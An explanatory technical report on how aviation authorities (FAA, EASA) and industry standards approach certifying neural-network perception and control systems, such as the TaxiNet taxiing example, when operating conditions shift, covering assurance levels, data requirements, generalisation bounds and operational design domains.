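# Certifying Learned Controllers When Operating Conditions Change

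## Learned controllers, certification and changing conditions

A learned controller is a perception or control system whose behaviour comes from training data instead of written rules. Examples include a neural network that estimates a car's position in its lane and one that turns camera images directly into steering commands. The engineer of a conventional autopilot writes down how the aircraft should respond to each measurement, and another engineer can check that rule. For a learned controller, an optimisation procedure adjusts hundreds to millions of numerical parameters until the outputs fit recorded or simulated examples. An inspector who reads those parameters learns very little about how the system will respond to an input unlike the examples.

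Aviation, road and military authorities nonetheless have to decide whether to accept such systems. The hard part is environment shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and tested and those in which it operates. Sun angle, weather, road markings and traffic all change, and evidence gathered in one set of conditions does not automatically apply in another. For military systems, *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), warns that problems with the quality, availability and bias of data may lead to unpredictable outcomes, including violations of international law.

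### A camera-guided taxiing system

Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system, for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) describe the system in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, and a handwritten controller converts the estimate into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement is that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the runway centreline under different lighting, on different runway layouts and over tyre marks.

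The network's estimate consists of two numbers. One is the sideways offset p, or cross-track error, which *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) defines as the distance from the nose wheel to the centreline, together with the side on which the wheel lies. The other is the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use this steering law:

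φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here φ is the steering angle, with p in metres and both angles in degrees. The minus signs turn the aircraft back towards the line. Katz and colleagues model the motion over a time step Δt with two updates:

p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

The taxi speed v is 5 metres per second and the wheelbase L is 5 metres. The second update gives the change of heading in radians. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) note in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* that the controller acted once per second in the earlier analysis, so the time step is one second.

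*SAVER* (2024) uses the same law and starts with the aircraft 5 metres from the centreline and its nose pointing 10 degrees away from it. The law gives φ = −3.7 − 4.4 = −8.1 degrees. Over the next second the aircraft rolls another 0.87 metres outward, to 5.87 metres, while its heading error falls to about 1.8 degrees. The camera then takes a new image and the calculation starts again. The nose points back towards the centreline only after the second step, so the offset grows for a while even when every estimate is exact.

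Inexact estimates can take the aircraft off the true line even when the steering law works perfectly. Suppose that the network overestimates the offset by 1.6 metres in every image. The aircraft then settles where the estimated offset is zero, which is 1.6 metres off the true line and outside Boeing's limit. A constant heading error of 2.6 degrees has a similar effect, shifting the aircraft by about 1.55 metres (0.44 × 2.6 / 0.74).

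The published studies use networks of very different sizes for this task, so a result about one version does not establish the same for another. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a small network with 32 units in its hidden layers to guide a simulated Cessna 208B along a runway at Grant County International Airport. They reduced each colour image from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 grey pixels, and Katz and colleagues kept that format. The network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), for a similar taxiing system on an unmanned aircraft, has around 100 layers and over two million parameters. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) still uses the example, in a version that only sorts the offset into five ranges and the heading into three.

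### Learned perception, learned policies and the closed loop

TaxiNet uses learned perception, in which a network estimates a state and a written rule decides how to act on it. Other designs use data to learn the policy itself, which is the rule that maps a controller's observations to its actions. One common method is imitation learning, which trains a network to match the actions experts took in recorded situations.

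The difference affects how engineers can test the network. A simulator can supply the true offset and heading for each runway image, so they can measure the network's error on each one. A steering command has no single correct value, because several angles may be safe from the same spot, and whether one of them was a good choice depends on what follows. But a network that estimates offset and heading can sometimes be converted into one that steers. Julian and colleagues point out that the last layer of their network and their steering law are both linear, so they can merge the two into one network that maps images to rudder commands. The behaviour stays the same, but an inspector no longer has an intermediate estimate to compare with the true values.

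With either design, safety is a property of the closed loop of controller, vehicle and surroundings, in which each action changes the next observation. Julian and colleagues stress that checking single images cannot establish safety, because it leaves out the sequence of actions and observations.

In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) explain why errors build up in such a loop. A learned policy rarely reproduces the expert exactly. A small deviation puts the vehicle slightly off the expert's path, where the training data are sparser and the next error is likely to be larger, carrying the vehicle further off.

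As a rough calculation, suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each of T steps. If each mistake affects only the step on which it occurs, the expected number of bad steps is εT. If a mistake instead leaves the vehicle lost for the rest of the run, every later step is bad too, and the expected number approaches εT²/2. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of bad steps is 0.1 in the first case and about 5 in the second.

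That is a worst case, and feedback often leads to a better result. If TaxiNet misreads one image, the aircraft turns slightly the wrong way for a second, and the next image allows a correction. Problems arise when successive errors share a cause, such as a tyre mark that runs beside the centreline for fifty metres, or when an error moves the aircraft to a position that few training images cover.

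### What certification is

Certification is an authority's finding that the evidence about a product meets a rule. The European Union's civil aviation regulation defines it as recognition, "based on an appropriate assessment", that a product, part, person or organisation complies with the applicable requirements. The authority attests compliance by issuing a certificate. A declaration, by contrast, is a statement of compliance that a company makes on its sole responsibility. The regulation also provides for oversight, a continuing check on compliance. It does not cover military, police or firefighting flights, which remain the responsibility of the member states.

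Testing means running the system and recording what happens, so it is narrower than certification. Assurance is the planned work that gives people grounds for confidence in a design, including testing, reviews, analysis and record-keeping. An authority draws on all of this, but it judges whether the system meets the requirements in force. A certificate is therefore no evidence about a hazard that no requirement addresses.

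The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. Its guidance for large transport aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), grades failures by their effects and requires severe ones to be very unlikely. The aviation software standard DO-178 assigns an assurance level to each grade, with A the strictest.

| Class of failure | Typical effect on people | Allowed average probability per flight hour | DO-178 level |
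|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less; no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

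The strictest figure is about one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours, which is far more hours than any test programme can fly. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* traces it to the accident record of the 1970s, when there were roughly four accidents per million hours of operation. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, that was four per ten million hours, and the objective was set at less than one per ten million. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could kill, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate.

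This scheme was developed for parts that break, and a learned controller fits it awkwardly. The FAA separates failures from errors. A failure means that a component no longer functions as intended. An error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation (or by crew or maintenance staff), which may cause a failure but does not count as one. Engineers can estimate from records how often a pump seizes. A network that misreads a tyre mark has not broken as a pump does, because its parameters determine its output and it will make the same mistake again on the same image. That looks much more like a design error. Exhaustive testing cannot find every design error in a complex system, so the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where the consequences are worse.

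The FAA says that a design that meets the numbers provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient" evidence of compliance. It also does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, whatever its probability. This is one reason to use runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor can overrule the learned part.

### Four kinds of shift

The FAA's figures are averages: the expected number of failures over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their total flight hours. An average of this kind depends on the mix of conditions. Let P(c) be the share of operation that takes place in condition c, and r(c) the failure rate in that condition. The overall rate is then

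R = Σ P(c) r(c)

with the sum running over all conditions. Environment shift can enter this formula in four ways.

The simplest change is in how often known conditions occur. Suppose, with invented figures, that a taxiing system fails once in 100,000 runs in ordinary daylight and once in 1,000 runs under a low sun. If low sun makes up 1% of the runs, the overall failure rate is about one in 50,000. If the airline moves its departures to the early morning and low sun then makes up 20% of the runs, the rate rises to about one in 4,800, even though the network is the same and no condition is new. To calculate the new average in advance, an engineer needs the failure rate in each condition, not just the old average.

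The controller's own actions may also cause a shift. For example, a policy trained on expert runs close to the centreline may drift 3 metres to one side, where the camera records views that were rare in those runs. P(c) now depends on the policy, so a new version of the network can change the mix of conditions even if nothing else at the airport has changed. Gahlawat and colleagues treat this shift separately from outside disturbances and errors in the vehicle model, because a perfect copy of the expert would remove this shift but not the disturbances or model errors.

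In new conditions, r(c) has no measured value. Katz and colleagues took the images for their model of the camera view from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and they left other weather and times of day to future work. A runway under snow would be a new condition for that model, and reweighting the old data cannot supply r(c) for it. A developer can exclude such cases by stating an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work. How many conditions are new depends on how finely one describes them. For example, training data may include images with low sun and images of wet tarmac but none with both.

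Finally, an adversary may choose the conditions. Someone who paints a false centreline on a taxiway is looking for the case where r(c) is highest and can present it every time, so the worst case matters rather than the average. Civil rules largely leave such attacks out of the failure calculation. The FAA counts gusts, runway conditions and bird strikes among external events but excludes sabotage. Armed forces cannot leave attacks out. When UNIDIR announced *Known Unknowns*, a report by its researcher Arthur Holland Michel on data and autonomous systems, it described conflict environments as adversarial and changeable, which makes representative data hard to collect.

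### Five senses of "predictable"

Authorities often ask that learned controllers be predictable but do not agree on what that means. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020) describes "significant ambiguity" about this in debates on autonomous weapons. The study it announced, Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), starts from the common demand that AI do what people expect, for reasons they can understand, and examines how predictable a system should be in a given use. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, whether or not the outcome is correct. This definition helps, but "what an AI system will do" can still mean a single output, a range, a frequency or a course of events. At least five properties are called predictability, and they require different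 evidence.

The weakest is repeatability, where the same input always gives the same output. A network with fixed parameters and no random element has this property because its output is a fixed calculation on the pixel values. Repeatability is of little use in practice, because even the small 8-by-16 image, at 256 grey levels per pixel, allows about 10³⁰⁸ different inputs, and a camera on a moving wing will hardly ever deliver the same one twice. The next image will be slightly different, and small changes to pixel values can cause large changes in a network's output. Julian and colleagues had this known weakness in mind when they kept their images and network small.

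A stronger property is that behaviour stays within stated bounds, for instance that the aircraft stays within 1.5 metres of the centreline for every image in a described set. Such a bound does not specify the exact steering angle at each second, which few people need to know. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) observes that in many situations anticipating a system's full behaviour is neither necessary nor practical. Repeatability does not guarantee the bound, since a deterministic network can send the aircraft off the runway in the same way each time.

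A known failure rate holds only for a given mix of conditions, and it does not identify which run will fail. Although the network is deterministic and always responds the same way to the same image, how often it encounters images it handles badly depends on the airport.

A warning before failure would let a pilot or a backup system take over. TaxiNet outputs an offset and a heading. If the camera shows a hangar wall, the network still returns both numbers, and it may be impossible to tell from them alone that they are worthless. Another component has to detect that the image is unlike the training data, early enough for the handover.

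A supervisor who knows the runway, the weather and the task should also be able to tell roughly what the aircraft will do next. But a learned controller may make a bad estimate because of a feature that the supervisor does not notice or would never think important. Holland Michel calls the failure modes of autonomous weapons "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

Repeatability is not necessary for the other four properties. A controller that adds a small random correction to each steering command never repeats itself exactly, yet it may stay within its bounds, have a well-measured failure rate, give warning of trouble and behave much as its operator expects. Which property matters depends on who has to rely on the system. The FAA's probability target allows for unforeseen failures, provided they are rare enough. An average over thousands of uses is much less useful to an officer who has to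 judge whether a particular use of a weapon is lawful.

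## Evidence from the development process: what aviation authorities ask for

When civil aviation authorities judge development assurance for software, they rely heavily on records of how the developer specified, wrote and checked the software. The industry standards ARP4754 and DO-178C organise those records, the first for the aircraft and its systems and the second for their software. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) describe the sequence in *ML meets aerospace*. Engineers specify what the aircraft must do and divide the functions among its systems. A safety assessment grades the possible failures, and each item of software or hardware then receives its own requirements and assurance level.

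### Tracing requirements to code

Under DO-178C, the developer must link every requirement to the code that implements it, every piece of code to a requirement, and every test to the requirement it checks. TaxiNet's handwritten steering law would fit this scheme easily. A requirement could state the formula for the steering angle, and one line of code would implement it. A tester could then enter an offset of 5 metres and a heading error of 10 degrees and check that the result is −8.1 degrees.

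The developer also measures structural coverage, the share of the code that the requirement-based tests have run. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At level A, the developer must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. If no test has reached a piece of code, either a test is missing or the code does something that isn't in the requirements.

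TaxiNet's neural network breaks the link between requirements and design because its behaviour depends on parameter values that no engineer chose. A hypothetical weight of 0.03 on the 57th pixel, for example, would not correspond to any requirement. A developer can still require the network to estimate the offset to within half a metre, and can still trace the routine that multiplies and adds the numbers. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the two bodies that are writing a standard for learned aviation systems, describes the machine's low-level design as "not directly traceable to functional needs". The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* attributes the problem to the assumption behind conventional methods that a designer can explain every aspect of the design.

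Structural coverage also stops being informative for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can yield 100% coverage. In ordinary code, a coverage report would show that no test had reached a branch for wet runways. A network has no separate branch for them and runs the same multiplications on every input, so its coverage figure is the same whether or not the tests included wet runways.

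### EASA's W-shaped process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a substitute, called learning assurance, in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. EASA defines learning assurance as the "planned and systematic actions" that justify, with adequate confidence, a claim that the developer has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The learned part should then meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Concept papers are guidance, not law, but by 2023 EASA was already applying them to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements an authority adds for a novel feature of one product.

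Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from aircraft requirements to code, and the right arm goes up from unit tests to tests of the whole system. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making the shape a W.

The developer starts with a plan and with requirements for the learned part, which comprises the model and the processing immediately before and after it. The requirements cover function, safety, security, the operational design domain and the detection of inputs outside that domain. Further requirements cover the data's accuracy, resolution, origin, labelling, completeness and representativeness. Because nobody can specify the model's weights, the developer specifies the examples it learns from, and these data requirements serve some of the purposes of detailed design requirements in ordinary software. Specialists then review the listed conditions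 and ranges, and any new requirement that emerges during training goes back to the safety assessment.

In the next step, data management, the developer collects, labels and cleans the data, then divides them into three sets for training the model, choosing between versions and final testing. In safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. EASA prefers test data from real recordings, with synthetic data added where appropriate.

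EASA also separates completeness from representativeness. Data are complete if they cover every part of the design domain. One way to check this is to divide the domain into boxes and count the examples in each. For the taxiing camera, suppose an engineer uses ten ranges of offset, ten of heading error, six of sun angle, five of brightness and four runway surfaces. With 100 images in each of the resulting 12,000 boxes, a single runway would require 1.2 million images. Data are representative if they follow the distribution that the system will encounter in operation. Standard statistical tests can compare distributions of time of day or brightness, but EASA warns that such simple quantities may not describe images well enough, since no one can list every possible background.

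A data set can only be representative of a stated mix of conditions. The airline's move to early-morning departures would make the taxiing images unrepresentative, although the records about them would still be accurate. EASA lists monitoring for this kind of drift among good practices for maintaining a model.

During training, the developer documents the network's architecture, loss function, starting values and error curves, and must provide evidence that the training is reproducible. The developer also keeps the data sets and tools under version control so that an investigator can later establish which data produced which model, and has to confirm that the system cannot continue learning in operation.

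The developer then evaluates the finished model on the test set. If it does badly, the developer may correct the data or the training settings and try again, but EASA notes that doing so may invalidate the test set and force the developer to collect a new one. A developer who keeps adjusting a network until it passes on one set of images has in effect used those images for training.

Implementation turns the trained model into a program for the aircraft's computer. Engineers freeze the parameters, convert the file format and may also switch to lower-precision arithmetic. The old standards apply again at this stage, because the program that runs the network is ordinary software. But the hardware may include graphics processors, which EASA says need guidance that does not yet exist, partly because the timing of their operations can vary.

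The developer runs the test set again on the target hardware, explains any difference from the earlier results and repeats the checks on noise and bad weather. The developer then connects the learned part to its real sensors and neighbouring systems and runs further tests against the requirements. A last step, which EASA calls "verification of verification", checks that all this work is complete, including an evaluation of performance across all pairs of design-domain parameters. The five parameters in the taxiing example give 474 pairs of ranges, far fewer than the 12,000 boxes that combine ranges of all five. Tests that covered every pair would include low sun on a wet surface, but they might never combine those conditions with an aircraft pointing ten degrees off the line. EASA separately asks that the test data cover the whole domain with "the necessary level of completeness", but it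 gives no number for that level.

### What EASA asks on generalisation and robustness

Generalisation means performing as well on new data as on the data used in development. EASA asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the gap G between the error measured in development and the error to expect in operation. One classical bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

G < √[(d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

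n is the number of training examples and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how complex a family of models is. The bound tightens with more data and loosens with more complex models. For a deep network, d is usually at least as large as the number of parameters. If d is two million, about the parameter count of the larger taxiing network described earlier, a gap of one percentage point would require roughly 250 billion training images. EASA concedes that for neural networks such bounds are often too large to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data.

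The fallback is to bound the error using only the test set, so that the bound does not depend on the model's complexity. By a standard inequality, about 23,000 independent test images are enough to show with 99% confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the measured rate. The images would have to come from many taxi runs, because successive frames from one run are not independent. One percentage point is also a wide margin for a system that reads an image every second, since it allows 36 more bad estimates per hour.

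Neither calculation covers environment shift, because both assume that the images in operation come from the same distribution as the images in development. That assumption fails when departures move to the early morning or when snow falls on a runway photographed only in summer. The statistical methods discussed later provide quantities that hold under weaker assumptions.

EASA's requirements on stability and robustness address changed inputs more directly. The developer first checks how much the learning algorithm's result changes when some training examples, their labels or the random starting values change. The developer then tests the trained model with disturbances such as sensor noise throughout the design domain. The final tests use adverse conditions (snow and fog, for a camera), inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs built to cause errors. EASA considers formal verification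 promising for this purpose but limited, in the current state of research, to checks around individual inputs.

These tests give direct evidence about behaviour under changed conditions, but only for changes that somebody anticipated. They have no preset pass mark, so the applicant defines and documents the acceptable levels, which generally depend on the use. Luettig and colleagues similarly complain that the whole paper lacks detailed guidance on how to satisfy its objectives.

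### MLEAP's trial of the methods

EASA managed a two-year research project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) to find workable methods, and the project published its final report in 2024. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the consortium of Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis worked on data representativeness, generalisation and robustness. The consortium evaluated methods on complex aviation examples and turned the W-shaped process into a generic development pipeline.

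EASA's Issue 02 includes MLEAP's conclusion that developers must assess the completeness of data case by case, with several methods and tools, and that this usually requires extensive expert judgement. A major difficulty is that developers seldom have reliable information about how often each phenomenon occurs in the design domain. This frequency is P(c) in the earlier formula, so uncertainty about it affects both the calculated failure rate and the choice of training images.

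These methods can miss an environment shift because they analyze only the data already collected. Principal component analysis compresses the data into two or three dimensions so that an engineer can look for clusters and empty patches, which might reveal a shortage of images with large offsets. But it derives those dimensions from the data, so if no image contains snow, there may be no visible gap where the snow should be. Another method compares samples in two data sets to see whether one represents the other. If both sets came from the same summer flights, they will match well even though both lack snow. Entropy-based analysis can identify regions so complex that the data probably represent them too thinly, but it also relies on the existing samples.

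Issue 02 left its methods for generalisation and robustness to be refined in MLEAP's later deliverables. Two years later, in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described the project's three topics as "central to making AI assurance practicable".

### The limits that authorities have set

EASA restricts what it will accept because experience is limited and some methods are missing. Under Issue 02, a learned part may not contain any item at assurance level A or B. Only level D is allowed for unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels. Issue 02 does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error in response to rewards. System designers are sometimes allowed to lower an item's assurance level when other components guard against the same failure, but developers may not do this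 for items inside the learned part.

Whether EASA would refuse a system like TaxiNet then depends largely on the safety assessment. If engineers classed an undetected steering error as hazardous, the network would need level B and EASA would refuse it for now. If they classed it as major, perhaps because the aircraft taxis slowly and a pilot is watching, the network would need level C and the application could go ahead.

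The industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, has a similar scope. SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write it. Draft 7, presented in August 2025, covers non-adaptive models trained by supervised learning, up to level C in aircraft. For air traffic software, which has its own scale, it allows software assurance level 2, one level beyond Issue 02. The draft leaves out information security, and therefore much of the problem of an adversary who chooses the operating conditions. It also leaves reinforcement learning to a second issue.

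The committee has not finished the standard. The first SAE ballot brought about 1,800 comments, and publication has slipped from the planned date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A report on what reinforcement learning would require has a target date of June 2027. The scope in Draft 7 may therefore still change.

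European regulation is also at the proposal stage. In November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a plan for a second proposal in 2026, which would add this generic framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists the first proposal among its recent work but does not list a second.

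Meanwhile the guidance has moved ahead of the rules. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge), and what EASA calls Level 3, or advanced automation, where a person supervises remotely or not at all. These levels describe how much authority the system has and are separate from assurance levels A to E. The change is significant for learned steering policies because they are commonly trained with reinforcement learning, which Issue 02 did not cover. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that the draft would also allow a one-level reduction in assurance for systems that make operations demonstrably safer, but an anonymous blog post is weak evidence for so large a concession.

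The FAA works in the opposite direction, from individual applications towards general standards. Its 2024 roadmap separates "learned" AI, whose designer keeps direct control of the algorithm, from "learning" AI, which adapts in the environment where it operates. The FAA wants different assurance methods for each and, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, will start with static models. Evidence gathered on a frozen model continues to apply to the system that flies, but the airport can still change. A frozen network that misreads new runway markings will keep misreading them until the developer releases a new version. A network that could update itself might adjust to the markings, but every update would put earlier test results in doubt.

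*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on FAA research from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI and assesses runtime protection. Its recommendations go further than the roadmap's first principle, which is to use existing requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate.

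### Learned systems on the way to approval

The best-documented case in civil aviation is Recommended Cruise Level, a small Collins Aerospace function that suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. Collins replaced its computationally heavy algorithm with a compact neural network. Because the function only gives advice, it sits at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, report that the company gave the FAA a description of the network and its design domain, the training data and process, and test results. The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, the document the FAA uses to settle novel certification questions. The approval covers the method of showing compliance, but not the product itself.

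The expected date of the first AI certifications in Europe has kept moving. Dubois (2024) reported in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* that EASA's framework would allow a system that assists a human operator to be certified in 2025. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois wrote that the first candidate would likely be a system that warns pilots of a runway overrun, followed by one that detects other traffic. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In its September 2026 account of its own work, EASA mentions guidance, research and rulemaking but no approved product.

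Luettig and colleagues stated in late 2024 that commercial aircraft carried no AI components. But according to the FAA's roadmap, developers used machine learning to produce the risk models in ACAS X, the newest family of collision avoidance systems. ACAS X takes its advice from tables that a computer optimised before flight, so whether it counts as a learned controller depends on the definition. Either way, it is very different from a neural network that interprets camera images. No case described here has a neural network steering an airliner, at any assurance level.

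### Care in development and behaviour in operation

One objection to this approach is that process evidence shows how carefully people worked but doesn't establish how the system will behave. A team could document every image, keep its test set separate, complete each step of the W, and still produce a network that follows a tyre mark off the runway.

Authorities already approve conventional software on evidence from its development process. DO-178C does not produce a failure probability for a program, and the FAA accepts development assurance instead. The W-shaped process also includes considerable evidence about behaviour, such as errors on unseen images and results in fog.

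The reply is right in principle, but the two processes produce different evidence. With ordinary code, an inspector can reason about how the finished product will behave in conditions that nobody tested. Anyone who reads the steering law can work out what it will command at an offset of 7.3 metres in a snowstorm, because the command depends only on the offset and the heading error. Conventional software can still fail in new conditions if its requirements were wrong, but an inspector can read and question those requirements. With a learned system, the inspector can check the records to see whether the data included snow. If it didn't, the records give little basis for predicting the network's estimate in snow.

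Luettig and colleagues built ADIMA, a system that uses small networks to recognise which lamp or other device is plugged into an aircraft's electronics, and took it through two certification approaches. They showed that they had complied with EASA's development process and met key objectives, though many others did not apply because EASA had written them for systems that interact with people. They then tried the Overarching Properties, a framework developed with NASA and the FAA, in which the developer argues that the intended behaviour is right, that the system implements it, and that anything extra does no unacceptable harm. This exposed several "defeaters", reasons why the argument for the machine-learning part might fail. One case study by the system's own builders is limited evidence, but it shows that a team can follow the process and still find gaps when it has to argue directly for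 the system's behaviour.

The authorities' own limits support part of the objection. If learning assurance gave as much confidence as DO-178C does for ordinary code, EASA would have no reason to stop at level C. EASA says it will revisit the limit as experience accumulates.

For now, people handle some of the risk that the records cannot cover. Issue 02 includes a worked example from Boeing, an experimental auto-taxi system with a much wider task than TaxiNet's. The system receives the air traffic controller's spoken clearance, plans a route, avoids obstacles and operates thrust, brakes and steering. The crew watches throughout and can take over. Boeing also makes the pilots responsible for deciding whether the expected environmental conditions are suitable for using the system, so they need a statement of which conditions are suitable.

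## Stating where a system may operate: the operational design domain

Boeing's pilots can judge whether conditions suit the auto-taxi system only if someone has written down which conditions are suitable. This statement is the operational design domain (ODD), an idea that comes from road vehicles. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the road definition, which includes limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. For example, a carmaker might limit a system to motorways in daylight, without snow, at up to 100 km/h.

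For road vehicles, the ODD applies to the whole driving system. EASA instead uses "operational domain" (OD) for the whole system and "ODD" for only the learned part, which it covers in finer detail. A carmaker's ODD therefore corresponds to EASA's OD, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out. For the taxiing aircraft, the OD might list airports, weather and taxi speeds. The network's ODD would add image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from a vibrating wing.

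A learned part's ODD may differ from the operating range of the whole system. EASA allows the part to have stricter weather limits than the system, in which case a pilot or another component has to cover the remaining conditions. Occasionally the ODD is wider. A developer might train the taxiing network on offsets of up to 7 metres when the system allows only 5, so that the training data includes examples on both sides of the limit.

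*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a take-off function specified for altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train on, so the model's own domain starts at sea level.

### Writing the domain down

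The British specification BSI PAS 1883 (2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) sort road conditions into three groups. Scenery covers fixed features such as junctions and road surfaces. Environmental conditions include weather, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself.

Werner and colleagues adapt the ISO 34503 table for aviation. Each row names an attribute, gives its value and unit, and marks it as included or excluded. For the learned part, they add a group for influences from other aircraft components. They also add two columns for the expected distribution of values and the sensor that supplies them. Developers draft the table from the planned uses, then refine it with the help of existing standards and specialists.

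Another way to find the attributes is to work backwards from hazards. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (2025) uses a fault tree, which breaks a dangerous event into contributing events and links each to measurable conditions such as rain intensity or fog density. For the taxiing system, the tree might start with the aircraft leaving the centreline. One branch would lead to a misread line, then to glare, then to the sun's height and water on the surface.

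The table also needs a rule for omissions. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, a format from the standards body ASAM. In restrictive mode, anything the table does not mention is outside the domain, and in permissive mode it is inside. Restrictive mode is the safer default because a table that omits snow then excludes it. But it does not help with a feature nobody thought of, because no one will be looking for it. Werner and colleagues state that attributes missing from the table are presumed not to affect the system, and that the developer has to validate this presumption.

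The allowed range of one parameter may depend on another. For example, the taxiing system might allow a heading error of 10 degrees near the centreline but only 4 degrees when the aircraft is 5 metres from it, where a larger angle would move the line out of the image.

The ranges determine what data the developer needs. If the table includes a sun height of 0 to 10 degrees, the developer needs images from early morning or late evening. Their time stamps must also be accurate, although a four-minute clock error changes the calculated height by at most one degree. EASA also wants confidence that the data apply to the period of intended use, and photographs taken before the centreline was last repainted might no longer apply.

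### Ten parameters in five bands

Suppose the developer of the taxiing system settles on ten parameters and divides each into five bands.

| Parameter | Five bands | How the aircraft could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways offset | 1-metre steps up to 5 m | Satellite positioning |
| Heading error | 2-degree steps up to 10° | Inertial sensors |
| Taxi speed | 2 m/s steps up to 10 m/s | Wheel sensors |
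| Sun height | From 0–10° to over 50° | Clock and position |
| Sun direction | Five sectors around the camera | Clock, position and heading |
| Visibility | From 1 km to over 10 km | Airport weather report |
| Surface water | From dry to standing water | Airport report, often out of date |
| Wear of the centreline paint | From new to barely visible | Periodic inspection |
| Tyre marks near the line | From none to dense | Periodic inspection |
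| Image brightness | From dark to overexposed | The image itself |

This gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Recording one image of each, at one image per second, would take 113 days of continuous taxiing, even if no combination came up twice. Recording 100 images of each would take 31 years. No set of recorded images will cover them all. A simulator could render ten million images, but five more parameters would raise the number of combinations to about 30 billion.

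Some combinations are impossible or harmless, and the developer can remove them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) does this for VerticalCAS, a system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The system has five state variables, but the chosen bands gave 55,296,000 combinations. Treating the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed each as a single band cut this to 192,000.

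Stefani and colleagues then removed encounters in which the aircraft were already separating vertically or could not get close enough in time. At the maximum vertical speed of 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft covers 320 feet in six seconds, so with six seconds left, only aircraft within 420 feet of each other vertically can come within the 100 feet that counts as a near-collision. This left 76,416 combinations. The 1.97 million states recorded in the team's existing simulations covered only 2,001 of them, or 2.6%.

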